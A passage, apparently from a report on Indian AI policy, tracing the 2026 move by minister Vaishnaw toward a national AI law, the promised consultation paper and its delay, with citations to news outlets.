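Sahiba's article took no position on an AI law, so this change neither vindicates nor contradicts it. Her focus on applications still had official support in September, when ministry sources contrasted India's "people-centric" uses of AI with foreign worries about frontier models, according to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026). A month later Vaishnaw said the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law, as Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported.

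It is unclear what the law would require. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. He added that a law alone couldn't regulate AI and that industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). He also wanted a "techno-legal approach", which means building legal requirements into the software. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). It is still undecided whether the institute will get a legal right to test those models, and Sahiba's article didn't address the question.
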